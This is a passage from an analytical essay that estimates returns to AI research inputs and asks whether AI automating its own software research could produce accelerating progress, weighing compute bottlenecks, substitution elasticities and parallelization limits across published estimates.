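They also propose testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers need little compute to make progress, and leaving compute out of the research input matters less. The existing evidence is anecdotal and mixed. Muon came out of the speedrun, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later used it for training. But Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A useful study would report what share of small-scale gains survives at large scale. Few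 organizations could afford to run one because, as Ho and Whitfill note, testing at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model.

Ho and Whitfill also want controlled experiments on how much progress comes from better data. Developers could train the same network on older and newer text, then train older and newer networks on the same text. Chance would affect the results less than it does in statistical studies of published models, where algorithms and data change together.

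A slowdown in compute growth would be a natural experiment. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress in the length of task that AI systems can complete, with compute for experiments as the only research input. In this model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in task length. When the model also includes human researchers, whose number keeps growing, growth in task length falls by about 45%. A much smaller observed fall would suggest that compute matters less than the model assumes. It would not help estimate r, however, because in the simpler version growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute whatever the value of r.

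### Whether better data would settle the question

One objection to this program is that machine learning researchers already publish many comparisons of algorithms, datasets and scales, so new experiments may add little. Another is that the important uncertainty is about which obstacles, such as poor generalization or the need for many examples, stop AI from doing particular research tasks. On this view, researchers who want to know whether AI can speed up its own development should study those obstacles instead of refining a single number.

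Gundlach and colleagues' work is a reasonable reply to the first objection. Their networks had at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, but the results still changed how Epoch AI interprets the earlier estimates. The second objection is harder to answer, because even a precise r for solvers or image classifiers would be little help in determining which research tasks AI can do. But the two kinds of study use different evidence, and the solver tests need few resources.

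Companies could also settle some questions without experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests measuring growth in research input as the average growth of researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI systems for research, weighted by each one's share of spending. This would replace a guessed weight for compute with an observed one. The paper lists no public data on the compute that runs AI systems for research, and asks companies to publish their spending on all three inputs and a suitable price index.

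Better input data would still leave the output uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that software for language models improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Because r depends on the logarithm of this gain, its value at the top of the interval is more than five times its value at the bottom for the same input data.

Experiments on people also measure only part of r. A trial with randomly assigned budgets can show how much extra compute speeds up progress now, which depends on lambda, but beta can only be estimated after the field has advanced. A trial of a few months would probably cover too few doublings to estimate beta. The speedrun took about two years to cover nearly five doublings, and linear programming took twenty years to cover three.

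## What the pattern says about AI improving AI software

Forecasters use the estimates from these narrow fields to predict how quickly AI could improve itself. Forethought cites all five estimates, giving vision the most weight, and concludes that once AI systems could do all AI research, progress would have a fair chance of accelerating with a fixed amount of hardware.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could change the economy, takes a return of about 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues, close to the average of 1.23 for the four estimates other than SAT. But research input in the model is money, and Epoch AI assumes that 1% more spending adds only about 0.35% to effective research labor. It therefore cuts lambda from 0.4, roughly the chess value, to 0.14, while beta stays at 0.32 (0.4 divided by 1.25). The return to spending is then 0.14 divided by 0.32, or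 about 0.44, well below one. (A table in the appendix lists a default lambda of 0.0625, but the model's other constants fit 0.14.) Epoch AI also caps software efficiency at 100,000 times its 2025 level and slows progress toward that cap.

### Research done per unit of compute

When AI systems do the research, the output that matters is how much research a fixed stock of computers can do. None of the estimates for the five fields measures this. The vision estimates use training compute and the reinforcement learning estimates use experience, and these units are furthest from it. The estimates for chess, SAT and linear programming use running speed, which is closer because a program that runs twice as fast can do twice as much work.

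Better AI software can produce more research on the same computers in two ways. Systems that need less computation to run can work in larger numbers, and more efficient training can make each system more capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats these as separate kinds of efficiency, each with its own feedback effect. The two effects add up, so together they can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. An r based on training compute measures only part of the combined effect.

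The vision estimate measures training efficiency, so it has to be converted into the amount of research work that AI systems can do. In *GATE*, a system that uses 100 times as much computation to run performs like one trained with ten times as much. A tenfold gain in training efficiency, used to train a more capable system, would therefore cut the computation needed to run it on the same task a hundredfold. Each doubling of training efficiency would count as two doublings of research work, which would raise the vision estimate from 1.44 to about 2.9. Figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* imply that each doubling of training efficiency counts as one to two doublings of research work, which gives an r of 1.4 to 2.8.

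These two calculations are not independent, because both use a 2023 report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. With the default settings in *GATE*, the exchange is also limited to a factor of 100,000 in the compute needed to run a system, which corresponds to about eight doublings of training efficiency. After that, a better-trained system could still do harder tasks, but it would no longer do the same tasks with less compute.

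Being able to do harder tasks may matter more than doing the same tasks with less compute. Ho and Whitfill note that an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. If a smarter researcher is worth many ordinary ones, returns measured by the amount of research work AI can do could be much higher than the published estimates. But if output is measured as intelligence itself, it has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, and the returns would be lower.

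### An estimate from OpenAI's growth

Ho and Whitfill estimated an r of about 0.96 for OpenAI without using papers as a stand-in for research input. They divided software growth of 1.1 a year by input growth of about 1.15, which they calculated with a weight of 0.67 on compute. To set this weight, they assumed that the effect of compute on research matches its share of research spending, as it would in a competitive market, and they guessed that the share was between 0.59 and 0.75.

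This result applies while compute and staff both grow. If AI systems took over the research and the stock of hardware stayed fixed, only the number of researchers would grow. With a weight of one third on labor, doubling the number of researchers raises total research input by just 26%. Multiplying r by labor's weight gives an effective return of about 0.32, with a range of 0.23 to 0.40 across the weights that Ho and Whitfill consider plausible. The same correction lowers their estimates from paper counts for vision, reinforcement learning and language models from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63.

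The estimate of r also depends on how efficiency is measured. Forethought cites a training efficiency for language models that doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, and an informal estimate that the cost of running models of equal performance has halved every 3.6 months since late 2021. The second figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so Forethought uses a doubling time of 6 months for both kinds of efficiency. Dividing each growth rate by OpenAI's input growth gives an r of about 0.9 for training, 2.0 for running costs and 1.2 for the 6-month figure. With compute fixed, these become 0.30, 0.67 and 0.40, all below one.

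### Whether experiments get cheaper

Cutting r by two thirds assumes that better software does not help researchers get more out of a fixed supply of compute. Forethought expects it to help a great deal, since more efficient training reduces the compute each experiment needs. Abundant AI researchers could also look for bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and compare the result with all earlier ones. They could shift to work that needs little compute, such as writing better prompts or programs that coordinate several AI systems.

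Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency allows s doublings in the number of useful experiments on the same machines. With a weight of two thirds on compute, the effective return is

r × (1/3 + 2/3 × s)

At s = 0, this gives Ho and Whitfill's correction. At s = 1, experiments get cheaper as fast as software improves, and the original r applies. The table shows how large s would have to be for the loop to reach one if AI software had each of the published returns.

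| Source of r | r | Effective return with no cheaper experiments | s needed to reach one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.28 | not possible |
| OpenAI's growth | 0.96 | 0.32 | not possible |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Software value from *GATE* | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.18 | none |

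Only SAT solving, the field with the least reliable output figure, would pass if experiments did not come to need less compute. If AI software resembled vision, a little over half of each efficiency gain would have to carry over to experiments for it to pass.

The main doubt about s is whether experiments that use little compute stay informative. Developers mostly use efficiency gains to build more capable systems, and new ideas may need to be tested near the scale of the best system available. If every useful experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training run, better software doesn't let researchers run more experiments, and s is zero. But s could be close to one if researchers can learn what they need from small systems.

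Scale can also limit the gains from better algorithms. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only while there is enough training compute to make use of it. On fixed hardware, capabilities would then reach a ceiling, however many algorithms AI researchers found. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress was much faster on large systems, which is consistent with a milder version of this limit.

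The appendix also offers a reply. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their compute was growing and they had little reason to look for others. On fixed hardware, AI researchers would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The speedrun contest shows that algorithmic gains are possible at small scale, although recent ones have been small.

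### When labor cannot replace compute

The correction for fixed compute uses a Cobb-Douglas input, so adding researchers always helps, even if compute never grows. If research needs labor and compute in nearly fixed proportions, adding researchers soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu's data on how AI companies responded to changing prices support either view, depending on the price used.

Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If companies could not replace one with the other, they would have spent a growing share of their research budgets on people to make full use of the cheaper compute. They didn't, and the baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, so one can easily replace the other. But a single experiment near the size of the largest systems became more expensive, because those systems grew faster than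 prices fell. Companies also spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if researchers couldn't replace such experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of −0.10 when they used the price of a near-frontier experiment instead of the price of computation. A negative value is impossible in their model, but zero is well within the margin of error.

If the elasticity is close to zero, r no longer decides the outcome, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers would already be producing accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They prefer the version with near-frontier experiments but changed their views only modestly because of it. Their data cover four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek), and they had to assume that the ratio of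 research compute to training compute was the same in every company and year.

Intermediate cases limit the speed of progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2). At that value, with compute fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

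If labor and compute start with equal weight, this limit is 2^(1/|ρ|), which is 32 when ρ is −0.2. With the same ρ but two thirds of the weight on compute, it falls to about 8. With equal weights and the elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 that Growiec and colleagues found for US research, it is between 5 and 16. These figures assume a lambda of 1. With the chess lambda of 0.39, a 32-fold rise in research input would increase the pace only about fourfold.

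A limit of 30 would still allow a large speedup. The acceleration would end as the pace approached the limit, and each further gain would then take longer because ideas keep getting harder to find.

### How many researchers can work at once

The Jones law also lets a large enough research team reach any pace, even with a lambda below one. With the chess lambda, a thousand times as much research raises the pace 15-fold, and a million times as much raises it 225-fold. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that such an unlimited pace is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test each change, and some changes have to wait for others.

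Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds a second limit on research input, which can grow only as fast as the tools that let researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. He calls these tools parallelization technology. He sees three possible outcomes when AI systems do the research. If the tools improve at least as quickly as the supply of researchers grows, the usual condition on r still applies. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology being researched, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't keep raising it.

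In Trammell's model, too, an explosion on fixed inputs won't happen if software has improved more slowly than its research input has grown. If software has improved faster, as most of the narrow-field estimates suggest, an explosion is possible but no longer guaranteed. He expects human researchers to have been scarce enough in the past that their tools rarely held them back, so the records from chess, vision and SAT solving contain little information about this second limit.

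AI systems may be easier to coordinate than human researchers. Copies of a system can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without any training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain in how many can usefully work together. But identical copies tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore hardly more ideas than ten would. Long training runs also slow progress, because each step has to wait for the one before. Forethought replies that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better system.

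Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how progress scales over a fixed period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a related experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. AI agents working on the speedrun found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Human contributors' labor cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from one run, and newer systems may keep finding improvements for longer, so this is only an early sign that extra AI labor can quickly stop helping.

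### A calibration for current AI systems

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how much more research gets done when AI systems become slightly more capable, which avoids having to choose a formula for how labor and compute combine. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI systems. A 1% gain in software efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. The paper sets the return to research at about one because software efficiency and research input both roughly tripled each year. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

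The evidence suggests a smaller gain. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's researchers estimated that using AI made them about four times as productive, which comes to 9% per point. This is probably an overestimate, since people tend to misjudge how much tools help them and labor is only part of research. Even with this estimate, the three terms multiply to about 0.56, well below one.

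Among the five narrow fields, only the return for SAT solvers would put current AI systems past the threshold, which would then be about 4% per point. The threshold would be about 19% with the chess return and about 11% with the vision return. With the reinforcement learning return, it would be just under 10%, still slightly more than the measured gain.

The gain per point is probably rising, because more capable systems can do more of the work. According to the paper, moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The return of one was therefore estimated from input growth that is now out of date. If this coding compute had even a 5% weight in research input, input would have grown fast enough over those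 months to lower the return to about 0.7, unless software progress had also sped up.

AI may also speed up only part of the research. According to the paper, AI should help most with work whose results people can check easily, such as making training code faster, and less with work whose results are harder to check, such as designing new kinds of systems. Chess programs, solvers and image classifiers all have outputs that are easy to check. The returns estimated for them may therefore apply to the part of AI research that AI can speed up first, while the rest continues to hold back progress.

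Two of the paper's co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a July 2026 note for METR. They don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, so they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### What returns below one still allow

Even if the effective return is below one, the first AI systems able to do all AI research could greatly speed up progress for a while by adding a large amount of research labor at once. Forethought estimates that the computing power used to train a leading system could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number will reach many millions within a few years. But the first such systems may think very slowly. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one second, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

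The Jones law shows how long such a speedup would last. Suppose automation multiplies research labor by J, hardware stays fixed, and the effective return r stays constant and below one. The pace of progress jumps and then falls back as ideas get harder to find. By the time it has returned to its level before automation, software efficiency has doubled

log₂(J) × r / (1 − r)

times. The table gives this number for a tenfold and a thousandfold increase in research labor.

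| Effective return | Doublings after a tenfold increase | Doublings after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (OpenAI's growth, compute fixed) | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 7.8 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 90 |

The number of doublings rises steeply as the return approaches one. At 0.9, a tenfold increase in labor would bring 30 doublings, or a billionfold gain. *GATE* sets a ceiling of 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings, so the software would reach its limits long before the speedup faded. At 0.32, a thousandfold increase in labor would bring a gain of about 26-fold.

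Lambda determines how quickly these gains arrive. At OpenAI's recent pace, a 26-fold gain would take about 35 months. With a lambda of 1, a thousandfold increase in labor would make software progress ten times as fast at first, and the same gain would take about 14 months. With the chess lambda, progress would be about 2.5 times as fast at first, and the gain would take about 23 months.

Hardware is unlikely to stay fixed for that long. More capable AI systems earn more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips and better data. In the fullest model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, these economic effects add to the feedback from software, so the two together can exceed one even if software alone falls short. According to the paper, the economic effects will probably work more slowly, since companies have to raise money and build data centers first. The paper does not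 yet estimate how large these effects are.
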